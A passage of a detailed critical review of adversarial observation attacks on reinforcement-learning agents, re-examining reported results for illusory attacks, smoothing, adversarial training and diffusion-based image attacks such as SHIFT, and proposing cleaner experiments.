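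- The perfect illusory attack is the mirrored episode. It needs no training and has no effective budget.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used Kumar and colleagues' published code for smoothing and the original ATLA code for adversarial training, which alternates between training the victim and training a norm-bounded attacker. They also trained a victim against an illusory attacker, which is a different defence from standard ATLA.

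### The average scores

The table gives the adversary score averaged over the four tasks, in per cent. A higher score is worse for the victim.

| Attack | B | No defence | Smoothing | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP | 0.2 | 87 | 62 | 79 |
| Illusory | 0.2 | 67 | 59 | 65 |
| Perfect illusory | No limit | 57 | 53 | 65 |
| Illusory | 0.05 | 55 | 47 | 76 |

At the larger budget, smoothing lowered the SA-MDP attack's score by 25 points, but the illusory attack's by only 8 and the perfect illusion's by only 4. ATLA did little against either trained attack, and the perfect illusion harmed victims trained with ATLA more than undefended ones. At the smaller budget, ATLA raised the illusory attack's score by 21 points, although the caption of the table reporting this result states that the defences lower the score.

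These changes are the basis for calling the defences ineffective against illusory attacks, but the scores themselves suggest a different conclusion. At the larger budget, smoothed victims had scores of 62, 59 and 53 under the three attacks, so the illusory attack did them no more harm than the SA-MDP attack did. The SA-MDP attack was clearly the most harmful to ATLA victims. Smoothing reduced the illusory attack's score by fewer points largely because that score started 20 points lower.

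### Returns in single tasks

An average over four tasks can hide a defence that works in one and fails in another. In CartPole at B = 0.05, smoothing raised the return under attack from 9.3 to 165.4 out of 500. A return of 9.3 is close to the lowest possible, since the pole falls after about nine steps if the cart is pushed the same way every time. A victim that ignored its observations could not have reached 165.4, because the best fixed plan in CartPole lasts only about 40 steps. Smoothing therefore preserved some useful information about the real pole, although the victim still lost two thirds of the possible return.

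The two robots give a different picture. The table shows their average returns, rounded to whole numbers.

| Task | Attack | B | No defence | Smoothing | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-MDP | 0.05 | 144 | 489 | −206 |
| Hopper | Illusory | 0.05 | 408 | 490 | −79 |
| Hopper | SA-MDP | 0.2 | −762 | 255 | −275 |
| Hopper | Illusory | 0.2 | −158 | 238 | −108 |
| Hopper | Perfect illusory | No limit | 679 | 239 | 60 |
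| HalfCheetah | SA-MDP | 0.2 | −1,644 | −37 | −1,444 |
| HalfCheetah | Illusory | 0.2 | −179 | −31 | −65 |
| HalfCheetah | Perfect illusory | No limit | 6 | −34 | 153 |

Under the perfect illusion, both defences made Hopper much worse. The undefended agent earned 679, compared with 239 with smoothing and 60 with ATLA. HalfCheetah also did slightly worse with smoothing. Smoothing still lowered the perfect illusion's average score from 57 to 53, so all of that improvement must have come from CartPole and Pendulum.

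Many of the ATLA results vary widely between runs. In Hopper at B = 0.2, ATLA raised the return under the illusory attack from −158 to −108, but the standard deviations are 225 and 107. This difference could easily be chance, as could the change in the average score from 67 to 65.

### What smoothing may have cost

The smoothed robots' returns hardly depended on the attack. Under three different attacks, the undefended HalfCheetah had returns of −1,644, −179 and 6, while the smoothed one had returns of −37, −31 and −34. The smoothed Hopper's returns also varied little, ranging from 238 to 255 at the larger budget and differing by one point between the two attacks at the smaller budget. All of these differences between attacks on the smoothed robots are smaller than the standard deviations.

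The simplest explanation is that these returns depended mainly on the defence, and the attacks had little effect. If the smoothed Hopper earned 900 without an attack, three very different attacks would each have had to remove about 650 points. It probably earned roughly 240 even when unattacked. Its higher return at the smaller budget also fits this explanation if Franzmeyer and colleagues used less noise there.

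HalfCheetah rewards the robot for moving to the right, so a return of about −34 over 300 steps means that it made essentially no progress. An attack can't lower the return much if the robot isn't moving. With smoothing, the return was more than 1,600 points higher than the undefended robot's under the SA-MDP attack, but the smoothed policy may never have worked, even without an attack.

Confirming this would require the smoothed victims' clean returns, but Franzmeyer and colleagues report clean returns only for undefended victims. They could have obtained the missing figures from their runs of the perfect illusion attack. Under that attack, the victim controls an imaginary robot in what is statistically a clean episode, so the rewards the imaginary robot would have earned average out to the victim's clean return. Franzmeyer and colleagues needed only to record these rewards alongside the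 real ones.

ATLA's results in Hopper have two possible explanations. The ATLA victim may have been a poor hopper to begin with, since adversarial training can greatly reduce clean return, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' humanoid robot. Or it may have hopped well but relied more on its observations for balance, which would make any illusion more damaging. The undefended Hopper may keep most of its return in the mirrored episode because movements that suit the imaginary robot also roughly suit the real one, although the trained attacks show that other false observations can reduce its return. The published returns aren't enough to tell whether the training failed to produce a good hopper or produced one that was more vulnerable to consistent attacks.

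### The conference version's figures

Franzmeyer and colleagues presented the 2023 version at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. The 2024 ICLR version has a different defence table, which covers only norm-bounded attacks. The new table adds the MNP (minimum-norm perturbation) attack from the smoothing paper by Kumar and colleagues. This attack needs no training but works only when the victim chooses from discrete actions, so its scores come from CartPole alone. The table has no ATLA scores for MNP.

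| Attack | B | No defence | Smoothing | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNP | 0.05 | 3 | 64 | – |
| SA-MDP | 0.05 | 85 | 50 | 75 |
| MNP | 0.2 | 97 | 97 | – |
| SA-MDP | 0.2 | 87 | 72 | 79 |

In the text, Franzmeyer and colleagues report average improvements of 61% for smoothing and 10% for ATLA at the small budget, and of 15% and 8% at B = 0.2. Three of these figures are percentage-point differences between scores in the table for a single attack, SA-MDP, rather than averages over several attacks (85 − 75 = 10, 87 − 72 = 15 and 87 − 79 = 8). The 61% is not, since smoothing reduced the SA-MDP score at the small budget by 35 points. The only score that smoothing changed by 61 points is the MNP score at B = 0.05, which rose from 3 to 64. If the 61% comes from there, the paper reports a deterioration as its largest improvement.

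That row also provides a rough check on how much smoothing itself lowers the agent's return. The small MNP attack barely affected the undefended CartPole agent, which still earned 485 out of 500. The smoothed agent scored 64, which corresponds to a return of about 190 on the plainest reading of the scoring rule. Because the attack was so weak, most of the smoothed agent's loss probably came from the noise. Its return is also not far from the 165 recorded in the 2023 version, which again suggests that the smoothed agent earned similar amounts whatever the attacker did.

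If Franzmeyer and colleagues had calculated the adversary score by comparing the smoothed agent with its own clean return, a weak attack would presumably have had a low score. A score of 64 makes sense if they compared every agent with the undefended agent's clean return of 500. The score would then combine the return lost to the defence with the damage done by the attack, and the 47 for the illusory attack under smoothing at B = 0.05 could consist largely of the loss from the defence.

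Other figures conflict too. The text first gives the two budgets as 0.02 and 0.2, but then reports results for 0.05, which is also the value in the table, so 0.02 is probably a slip. At B = 0.2, the SA-MDP attack scores 62 against smoothing in the 2023 version and 72 in the ICLR version. Its scores against the undefended and ATLA victims are 87 and 79 in both. One of the smoothing figures may be a misprint. Compared with no defence, smoothing lowered the attack's score by 25 points if 62 is correct, or by 15 if 72 is.

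The illusory attack also became more harmful between the 2023 version of the paper and the ICLR version. In Hopper at B = 0.05, an undefended victim's return under the attack fell from 408 to 209. At B = 0.2 it fell from −158 to −261, and in HalfCheetah from −179 to −241. The results for the SA-MDP attack and the perfect illusion are identical in both versions, so the difference comes from the illusory attack itself. The scores for defended victims all come from the earlier, weaker attack, so they may understate how much a well-trained illusory attack can harm a smoothed or ATLA victim.

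### Reviews and follow-up work

The web page *ICML Rebuttal illusory attacks* collects four reviews of the paper's ICML submission and the draft replies. The reviewers' ratings ranged from borderline reject to accept. One reviewer noticed that, according to the defence table, existing defences helped only slightly against the older attacks but greatly against perfect illusory ones, and asked why. According to the draft reply, the entry in the bottom right corner of the table should have been 73, not 23, and the effect didn't exist.

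Two reviewers also objected to the choice of tasks. They noted that much recent work on observation attacks uses Atari games, whose observations are images, and that results on four fairly simple control tasks may not carry over. Franzmeyer and colleagues replied that Hopper and HalfCheetah have larger observation and action spaces than the other two tasks, and that the Atari studies the reviewer cited used attacks calculated from the network's gradients rather than learned by trial and error. They agreed that learned attacks on images deserved study.

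No independent replication of the defence results seems to have appeared. The closest follow-up is *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a master's thesis by Jain (2024) at San José State University. Its advisers included Christian Schroeder de Witt, a co-author of the original paper. Detectability is hard to calculate exactly because the probability of each false observation depends on everything the victim has observed and done before. The ICLR version includes an exact calculation for a one-step task, and Jain extends the formulation to two steps. In a custom environment, the resulting attack greatly reduced the victim's reward and was hard to detect. The thesis's abstract describes no test of smoothing, adversarial training or any other defence, so it supports the claim that such attacks can be learned, but not that defences fail against them.

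### Size against consistency

A false observation can defeat a defence because it is far from the truth or because it is consistent with the victim's history. The 2023 paper attributes the failure to illusory attacks as a class. The ICLR version instead calls the defences ineffective "for large perturbation budgets", and the attacks it uses to show this are all norm-bounded. Franzmeyer and colleagues don't mention the defences' performance in the ICLR abstract. The explanation for the failure had changed from the attack's consistency to its size, and consistency now explained how a large attack escapes detection.

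The MNP results in the ICLR table show that a large perturbation budget can be enough to defeat smoothing. MNP makes no attempt to respect CartPole's mechanics, yet at B = 0.2 the score under this attack was 97 with or without smoothing. Against the SA-MDP attack, which doesn't rely on consistency either, smoothing gained 35 points at the small budget but only 15 at the large one.

Only a comparison of attacks with the same budget could show that consistency matters separately. The illusory attack obeyed the same B as the SA-MDP attack, and according to the reply in *ICML Rebuttal illusory attacks*, the two implementations are very similar once the penalty for inconsistency is removed. Comparing them is therefore close to a test of that penalty alone. At B = 0.2, the penalty reduced the average score from 87 to 67 for undefended victims, from 62 to 59 for smoothed victims and from 79 to 65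 for ATLA victims. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, the illusory attack never left a defended victim clearly worse off than the SA-MDP attack did with the same budget.

The theory predicts this, since the consistent attacks within a given budget are a subset of the norm-bounded ones. Consistency benefits the attacker by lowering the chance of detection.

With ATLA at B = 0.05, the illusory attack's score rose from 55 to 76. This apparent exception is little evidence about consistency in particular, because the ATLA victims did about equally badly under the SA-MDP attack, which scored 75 at the same budget in the ICLR table. In Hopper, ATLA also reduced the return under the SA-MDP attack, from 144 to −206, although it is designed to resist norm-bounded attacks.

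Part of the difficulty comes from the tasks. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* distinguishes "neural" attacks, which exploit a flaw in the network while the input keeps its meaning, from "semantic" attacks, which show the victim a different situation. Smoothing and adversarial training are meant for small changes that leave the meaning intact, so semantic attacks should be harder for them to resist. In image classification, size and meaning usually change together, because turning a picture of one object into a picture of another usually takes a much larger change than a neural attack needs.

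That distinction is much less clear when an observation consists of a few physical measurements. Changing the pole's angle slightly describes a slightly different pole, so even a small norm-bounded attack changes the situation shown. The workshop paper gives an extreme case on a small grid with a goal and a cell of lava, where the smallest successful attack altered a single observation and moved the agent's apparent position by one cell. The false position was inconsistent with the agent's previous move. An attack can therefore change the meaning of an observation without respecting the dynamics, and the SA-MDP attack probably always does so on tasks like these. The two kinds of attack are easier to tell apart on images, because most small changes to pixels leave the depicted state as it was.

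One of the ICML reviewers worried that the results mixed up two features of the illusory attack, its agreement with the transition rule and its use of a penalty in the attacker's reward, and suggested adding reward penalties to the other attacks too. For example, an SA-MDP attacker could be penalised for the average size of its errors, with the penalty tuned until the attack harmed undefended victims as much as the illusory attack does. Undefended victims would then score the same under both attacks at the same B, but only the illusory attack would respect the dynamics. If smoothing and ATLA recovered more return against the inconsistent attack, and the defended victims' clean returns were known, the difference could reasonably be attributed to consistency. In their reply, Franzmeyer and colleagues clarified the notation of their algorithm but described no such experiment.

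## Whether training on consistent attacks helps

ATLA trains the victim against a norm-bounded attacker, whose false observations can break the environment's dynamics, for example by making a cart appear to jump from place to place. The victim never trains on false sequences that obey the dynamics, and this may be the only reason it fails against illusory attacks. If so, the remedy is to keep adversarial training but use illusory attacks in it.

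Theory supports this objection. Consistent attackers are a subset of the norm-bounded attackers with the same budget, so a victim that has to withstand only the consistent ones can guarantee itself at least as much return. Perfect training on consistent attacks would defend against them as well as possible, and so at least as well as ATLA.

### ATLA with an illusory attacker

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested training on consistent attacks in the 2023 version of their paper by replacing ATLA's norm-bounded attacker with an illusory one. They alternated between training the victim and the attacker every 400 steps, an interval they chose because it avoided oscillation. They found that training was most stable when both sides received equal amounts.

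Training victims on illusory attacks made little difference. At B = 0.2, the illusory attack had an average adversary score of 64 against these victims, compared with 65 against victims trained with ordinary ATLA and 67 against undefended victims. At B = 0.05, it scored 70 against victims trained on illusory attacks, 76 against those trained with ordinary ATLA and 55 against undefended victims, so training on illusory attacks still left victims worse off than having no defence.

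The averages combine very different results. The table shows the victims' returns under the illusory attack, rounded to whole numbers.

| Task | B | No defence | Ordinary ATLA | ATLA with illusory attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.05 | 9 | 21 | 45 |
| CartPole | 0.2 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Pendulum | 0.05 | −639 | −634 | −635 |
| Pendulum | 0.2 | −1,170 | −1,020 | −1,029 |
| Hopper | 0.05 | 408 | −79 | 140 |
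| Hopper | 0.2 | −158 | −108 | −85 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 | −149 | −67 | −117 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | −179 | −65 | −36 |

At the smaller budget, switching to consistent attacks in training helped in Hopper, hurt in HalfCheetah and made no difference in Pendulum. In CartPole it doubled the average return, but the standard deviation was 57, which is larger than the average. If this is the spread across the five training runs, one run of about 150 steps and four of about 20 would produce it.

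### Worse than ignoring the observations

The trained victims did worse than they would have by ignoring their observations, so lost information can't explain returns this low. Lost information would be the most pessimistic explanation, because no training method can help if the false observations reveal too little about the real state. In CartPole, the best fixed plan lasts about 40 steps whatever the attacker shows, but the victim trained on illusory attacks lasted 10 at B = 0.2. In HalfCheetah, a robot that applies no force earns about zero, but the trained victims earned −36 and −117.

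At B = 0.05, some useful information must also have reached the victim. Under the illusory attack in CartPole, the smoothed victim lasted 165 steps and the victim trained on illusory attacks lasted 45. Unless the attack on the smoothed victim was much less well trained, training missed a better policy that was available.

A lack of memory may account for part of the shortfall. The PPO software that Franzmeyer and colleagues used for their victims gives the policy only the current observation by default. Such a policy can't follow a 40-step plan, because it has no count of the steps taken, and it can't compare successive observations. But it could still choose actions at random, which keeps the pole up for about 20 steps on average, and it could stand still in HalfCheetah.

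Unstable co-training is the more likely main cause. A turn of 400 steps is shorter than one full CartPole episode and only slightly longer than one Hopper or HalfCheetah episode, so each side adapts to an opponent that is about to change. A related experiment suggests that the victim can learn something from this procedure, though not very well. When the attacker could falsify only the cart's position and velocity, the same co-training raised the victim's return from 10 to 182. This is still well short of what should be possible, because the victim could see the pole's true angle and angular velocity. Those should be enough to keep the pole up for most or all of the 500 steps, since the cart drifts slowly if the pole stays balanced.

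Four tasks with five runs each are too few to detect a small benefit. The fall from 76 to 70 at the smaller budget could be chance, since the standard deviations are 6 and 8. Although the test is good evidence that this training procedure failed, we can infer little from it about what a better one could achieve.

A small grid could separate these explanations, because the best possible returns there can be calculated. Suppose the victim has four moves to choose from and an episode lasts ten steps. A computer can try all of the roughly one million fixed plans, and the best of them gives the highest return that any victim can guarantee against attackers with no budget. The best response to a single frozen attacker with little memory is also manageable to compute. Researchers could then train victims with and without memory, against both a frozen attacker and one that keeps learning:

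- The gap between the clean return and the best possible return under attack would measure lost information.
- If victims with memory came close to the best possible return and the others didn't, memory would be the problem.
- If victims came close only against the frozen attacker, the alternation would be at fault.
- Repeating the test on a few hundred random grids would show whether the result depends on the choice of environment.

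### Attackers too strong to learn from

Adversarial training can also fail because the attack is too strong. An agent learns by comparing actions that earn more reward with actions that earn less, so it can't learn if the attack ruins every attempt. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published in January 2026, illustrates this with a narrow bridge. On open ground, where many positions lead to similar futures, an attacker can hide almost everything and the agent can still recover. The same attack makes crossing the bridge practically impossible, however long the agent trains. If there is another route, the agent should learn to take it, but if the bridge is the only way, the attack has to be weaker there for the agent to learn.

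The paper therefore limits the attacker by how much return it leaves achievable. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, for every state *s* and action *a*,

Q_attack(*s*, *a*) ≥ Q_worst(*s*, *a*) + α [Q_clean(*s*, *a*) − Q_worst(*s*, *a*)].

Each Q is the value of the best policy under one of three conditions: this attack, the worst permitted attack, or no attack. With α = 0.6, a victim adapted to the attack can still recover 60% of the difference between the worst case and the clean task. A higher α also makes the victim less likely to take a safer but less rewarding route. When the bound is nearly tight, the victim takes the safer route only if the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in the clean task, or 1.5 times when α = 0.6.

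The best policies for each condition are unknown in deep reinforcement learning, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the victim instead. A second network estimates the return for different sizes of attack in the current state. The method tries 40 sizes and sets the limit at the largest that preserves enough return. It then draws the attack size at random, with a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, so that the network also learns about stronger attacks.

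The experiments used one task, HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. The agent first trained for 20 million steps without an attack, then for 30 million under attacks on its observations. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well over a wide range of attack sizes, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained against a single attack size were robust mainly at that size. Training on random sizes gave broader protection, but these agents earned less reward than the α = 0.6 agent, both without an attack and at every attack size in the main comparison.

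All of these attacks were norm-bounded. The method would be hard to apply to consistent attacks because it changes the size of the error from state to state. If a consistent attacker suddenly reduced its error, the cart would appear to jump back towards its true position, which would violate the dynamics. Training could instead vary the share of episodes that contain an attack, or the number of sensors the attacker controls.

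In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, which is that a good policy exists but training gets stuck before reaching it. They keep CAR-DQN's assumption, under which ordinary training and training against the strongest attacker have the same ideal solution. But policy-gradient training improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps, which can happen at a mediocre policy.

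The strongest attacker makes such dead ends more common. It sharply lowers the return of any policy with a weakness, so training may have to pass through policies that do very badly under attack to get from one robust policy to a better one. In a toy task with two states and two actions, training ended at a poor solution from about a third of starting policies.

Li and colleagues propose training against a weaker attacker, which looks for the false observation that changes the victim's action probabilities most, whether or not that change lowers the victim's return. Their full method, BAR-PPO, also mixes in ordinary training. They trained 17 agents per method on four simulated robots and reported results for the median agent. Each cell below gives the clean return, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

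| Task | B | Ordinary training | Strongest attacker | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker reduced the clean return by between about a third and almost three quarters. BAR-PPO avoided most of that loss and was also more robust. Much of the improvement came from using a weaker attacker. Even without the ordinary training, training against the weaker attacker raised clean returns by 75% to 156% and worst-case returns by 4% to 209%, compared with training against the strongest attacker.

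These results make it more plausible that the victims trained on illusory attacks failed because of how they trained. They don't show that training against a weaker consistent attacker would solve the problem, because consistent attacks can change the best action, and the theory excludes attacks that do.

### Realistic attacks in other fields

Self-driving cars use models to predict where nearby vehicles will go from their recent positions. An attacker can mislead such a model by driving a carefully chosen path. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) generated paths that a real car could follow. They adjusted the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions, kept both within physical limits, and discouraged deviations of more than a metre from the original path.

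Their attack raised the average error of the AgentFormer model from 1.83 to 3.39 metres. They then compared adversarial training on their own realistic paths with adversarial training on an earlier attack from *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which broke the physical limits in about a tenth of cases. Under the realistic attack, training on realistic paths reduced the error to 2.54 metres, undoing 54% of the increase. Training on the earlier attack reduced it to 2.81 metres, undoing 37%.

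This is the clearest case in which training on the right attacks helped, but it also raised the share of predictions counted as misses when there was no attack, from 28.2% to 35.1%. Training on the less realistic paths raised that share to 37.8%. Cao and colleagues describe the defence as preliminary.

Realism can also make an attack much weaker. When Cao and colleagues corrected the earlier attack to respect physical limits, the error it caused fell from 2.34 to 1.88 metres, barely above the error without an attack. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) also found that requiring realistic, physically possible paths can greatly reduce an attack's effect. A training attacker that must obey the dynamics therefore needs a good search method, or the victim will train on attacks that hardly challenge it.

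Better training can matter as much as more realistic attacks. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, used attacks constrained only by a norm bound. With a bound of half a metre, standard adversarial training reduced AgentFormer's error under attack from 5.09 to 3.81 metres but raised its clean error from 1.86 to 2.52. Their method, RobustTraj, reduced the error under attack to 2.73 and raised the clean error only to 1.91. It removes randomness from the model while searching for attacks, also trains on clean data, penalises large changes in the model's internal summary of the past, and adds realistic artificial paths to the training data. In simulated driving under attack, the undefended model led to 10 collisions and RobustTraj to none.

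The opposite approach is to train on unrealistic attacks, which are quicker to generate, and hope that this also protects against realistic ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three fields, where realistic attacks took about 4 to 22,650 times as long to generate.

In text classification, training on unrealistic attacks helped against realistic ones, but less than training on the realistic attacks themselves. The realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one introduced misspellings such as "pKorly". On a set of offensive and harmless tweets, an undefended model classified 12% of the realistic attacks correctly. Training on misspellings raised this to 19%, and training on synonyms raised it to 43%. Generating up to four times as many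 misspelled examples didn't raise accuracy to the level reached with synonyms.

In detecting traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), training on unrealistic attacks worked as well as training on realistic ones. None of the unrealistic attacks obeyed the rules of real network data, such as total bytes being equal to connections multiplied by bytes per connection. Detectors trained on them still withstood every realistic attack in all three datasets, including one where the undefended detector had withstood none. In malware detection, training on unrealistic examples brought little or no benefit.

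Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction and size of the changes the attacks made. In the text and botnet tests, realistic and unrealistic attacks moved the examples in similar directions. In the malware test, the directions differed, and the unrealistic changes were also much smaller than the realistic ones.

In CartPole and the other control tasks, both training attackers may also have pushed the observations in similar directions. Replacing ATLA's attacker hardly affected the illusory attack's score at B = 0.2, and it changed the SA-MDP attack's score only from 79 to 82. But the scores could also be this similar because both training runs failed, and Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't compare the directions.

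In all of these fields, the attack does not change the correct answer. Malicious traffic is still malicious after an attacker disguises it, and Cao and colleagues kept their paths close to the originals because a large change could alter what the driver's past behaviour meant. The successes are therefore most relevant to consistent attacks with small budgets, where the observations still roughly indicate the true state.

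When too little information gets through, a model can learn to ignore its input. In a side experiment on RobustTraj, Cao and colleagues trained a model to complete a handwritten digit from its top-left quarter. The model drew digits that matched the quarter after training on clean images, but after training with adversarial noise it drew much the same digit whichever quarter it was given.

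## Tests on agents that act from images

Small changes to an image usually don't change its meaning, so tests on images can separate the size of a change from its effect on meaning better than tests on CartPole can. In November 2025, Sun and colleagues argued that defences for agents that act from images had looked strong mainly because earlier attacks could barely change what the images showed. They tested their diffusion-based attack, SHIFT, on one undefended agent and five defended ones.

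In the crosswalk example, SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian from an otherwise true scene, and SHIFT-I shows an imaginary drive that has already passed the crosswalk. Either way, the victim drives on and hits the pedestrian. In the road-crossing game Freeway, SHIFT-O can add a car to the true frame to make the agent hold back. SHIFT-I can show an imaginary stretch of the game in which moving forward is safe, although a real car is in the way.

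The other environments were Pong, two more Atari games, the shooter Doom, and the driving simulator AirSim. The victims received greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, and each result is an average over ten runs. SHIFT's image generator learns from clean play and needs no retraining for a new victim, but the attack uses the victim's value estimates to find harmful content.

### Returns when every frame is false

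Each cell below gives the return under SHIFT-O, then under SHIFT-I, with an attack at every step.

| Agent | Freeway | Pong | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 34.1 | 21.0 | 75 | 40.3 |
| Undefended | 1.2 / 12.2 | −21.0 / −21.0 | −354 / −318 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 / 19.4 | −21.0 / −20.8 | −375 / −337 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR | 20.2 / 20.2 | −21.0 / −21.0 | −300 / −310 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
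| CAR-DQN | 10.2 / 15.0 | −20.8 / −21.0 | −335 / −336 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 / 10.6 | −20.6 / −21.0 | −116 / −303 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 / 19.2 | −14.0 / −20.6 | −185 / −302 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

Except in Freeway, no defence gave a clear advantage over the undefended agent under SHIFT-I. In the Atari game BankHeist, every agent scored 0. In RoadRunner, also an Atari game, only CAR-DQN scored any points, and it got 260, compared with 13,500 for an unattacked agent.

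Noise did far less damage. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 29.0 under PGD (projected gradient descent, a standard gradient search) with a budget of 15/255, and 28.5 under a temporally coupled attack with the same budget. Under PGD with a budget of 1/255, it scored 30.0. Since raising the budget fifteenfold lowered the score by only one point, the defence itself probably causes much of the gap between 29.0 and the undefended agent's 34.1.

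Sun and Zheng had found that an agent that always moves forward in Freeway earns about 21 points, whatever it observes. Under SHIFT-I, DP-DQN earned about half that. SA-DQN and WocaR earned 19 to 20 points under both versions of SHIFT, close to the score for always moving forward. Lost information can't explain DP-DQN's low score, because an agent that ignores its observations scores higher.

Like the tests by Franzmeyer and colleagues, most of these results omit the defended agents' clean returns. A smaller test on PPO agents includes them. In Pong, an agent with DMBP scored 21.0 without an attack, 20.8 under PGD at 1/255 and −20.0 under SHIFT-I. In Highway, a driving task with continuous actions, DMBP earned 22.5 without an attack, 16.8 under a norm-bounded attack and 2.5 under SHIFT-I. In this test, the defence barely lowered the clean returns and worked against noise, so SHIFT must have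 caused nearly all of the loss.

### Where the defences partly held

Sun and colleagues also limited SHIFT to the quarter of steps where the victim's action mattered most. Under SHIFT-O, the victim received true frames at all other steps.

| Agent | Freeway | Pong | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 19.6 | −20.8 | 55 | 20.8 |
| SA-DQN | 27.6 | −20.8 | 62 | 6.7 |
| WocaR | 26.8 | −21.0 | −38 | 20.7 |
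| CAR-DQN | 20.8 | −20.0 | 61 | 20.7 |
| DP-DQN | 28.0 | −9.2 | 64 | 17.8 |
| DMBP | 31.0 | −9.8 | 65 | 22.8 |

DMBP kept 31.0 of 34.1 points in Freeway, 11 more than the undefended agent. Both diffusion defences also gained about 11 points in Pong, and DMBP raised the return in RoadRunner from 160 to 4,300. DMBP scored −0.6 in Pong, close to a tie, when SHIFT-O attacked only 15% of steps.

In Doom, DP-DQN kept 64.0 of 75.4 points, but the undefended agent kept 55.0, with a standard deviation of 14. Most of DP-DQN's return is therefore due to the weakness of the attack rather than to the defence. Scores also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. WocaR averaged −38 with a standard deviation of 202, which would fit a few disastrous episodes among mostly normal ones.

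SHIFT-I sends generated frames even between the quarter of steps chosen for attack, to maintain the imaginary sequence, but there it stops steering their content towards harm. The victim still receives almost no true frames, and every agent in Pong scored −20.2 or lower.

Nobody fine-tuned the defences against SHIFT. Sun and colleagues did fine-tune DMBP's diffusion model against an older attack that rotates or shifts the whole picture, using rotated and shifted frames. The agent then scored 20.0 in Pong under a rotation of 3 degrees and 18.8 under a shift. Similar fine-tuning might help against an occasional SHIFT-O attack, because the true frames in between still show the object missing from the false ones. It is less likely to help against SHIFT-I, whose false frames contain little that a denoiser could use to recover the true ones.

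### Changed content or a consistent history

SHIFT changes both what a frame shows and how well it fits the frames before it, so we can't tell from a victim's failure alone which change caused it. SA-DQN, WocaR and CAR-DQN must have failed because of what the frames showed. Sun and colleagues did not stack frames, so these agents chose each action from a single image and responded to it in the same way whether or not it fit the previous one. Consistency between frames can only have helped to hide the attack.

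Consistency could matter directly for DMBP, which predicts the true frame from the history. SHIFT-I hurt DMBP more than SHIFT-O did in all four environments. In AirSim, for example, DMBP's return was 20.8 under SHIFT-O but 6.2 under SHIFT-I. However, SHIFT-I also hides more of the real scene. Under SHIFT-O the victim still observes most of the real street, while under SHIFT-I it may observe a different street. Either SHIFT-I's greater consistency or the information it hides could explain the extra damage.

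A detail in Freeway favours the imaginary sequence as a cause of harm. The less often SHIFT-I steered the content, the worse DMBP did:

| Share of steps with steering | 100% | 50% | 25% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMBP's return in Freeway | 19.2 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 13.8 |

Unlike the steered frames, the unsteered ones also depend on the victim's latest action, so they should follow the game's rules more closely. In Freeway, the undefended agent and DP-DQN also did worse with less steering. The imaginary game may have done most of the damage by itself once it had departed from the real one, as happens in the mirrored CartPole episode. But in AirSim, more steering did more harm, so the result from one game is weak evidence for a general rule.

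Researchers could run a cleaner experiment without an image generator by showing the victim frames from a second copy of the game that responds to its actions. In a control condition, they could run many such copies and show a frame from a randomly chosen one at each step. The frames would be equally realistic and equally unrelated to the real game in both conditions, but only the single copy would give a consistent history. If DMBP did equally badly in both, consistency would not be adding to the damage.

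The comparison with noise also depends on how one measures the size of a change. A budget of 15/255 limits each pixel separately, so it rules out moving the ball in Pong but permits noise over the whole picture. Measured by straight-line distance, noise of 15/255 on all 7,056 pixels is as large as changing 24 pixels from black to white. Erasing a Pong ball is a smaller change than that, because the ball covers only a few pixels at this resolution. SHIFT may therefore defeat some defences with changes that are small overall but fall outside the kind of limit those defences assume.

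### The claimed three-way trade-off

Sun and colleagues propose a trilemma, in which current attacks on images can't change the content, fit the victim's history and stay close to the truth at the same time. In the example of a pedestrian at a crosswalk, faint noise leaves the pedestrian visible, SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian the victim has already seen, and SHIFT-I falsifies most of the scene.

The conflict is strongest in a deterministic environment. If the victim has a true history and knows its own action, only one next frame is possible, and any change of content breaks the sequence. Chance weakens the conflict. If the pedestrian has not yet stepped out from behind a parked van, a false sequence in which nobody ever steps out would fit the history, change the right decision and differ from the truth in only a small part of each frame. How much an attacker must give up therefore depends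 on the environment and on when the attack begins, so a defender shouldn't rely on this trade-off for protection.

The measurements don't clearly show a trade-off either. The table gives results for DP-DQN in Freeway. A low distance between successive frames counts as a good fit with the history, and a similarity of 1 means the false frame is identical to the true one.

| Attack | Return | Distance between successive frames (thousandths) | Similarity to the true frame |
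|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 1.63 | 0.746 |
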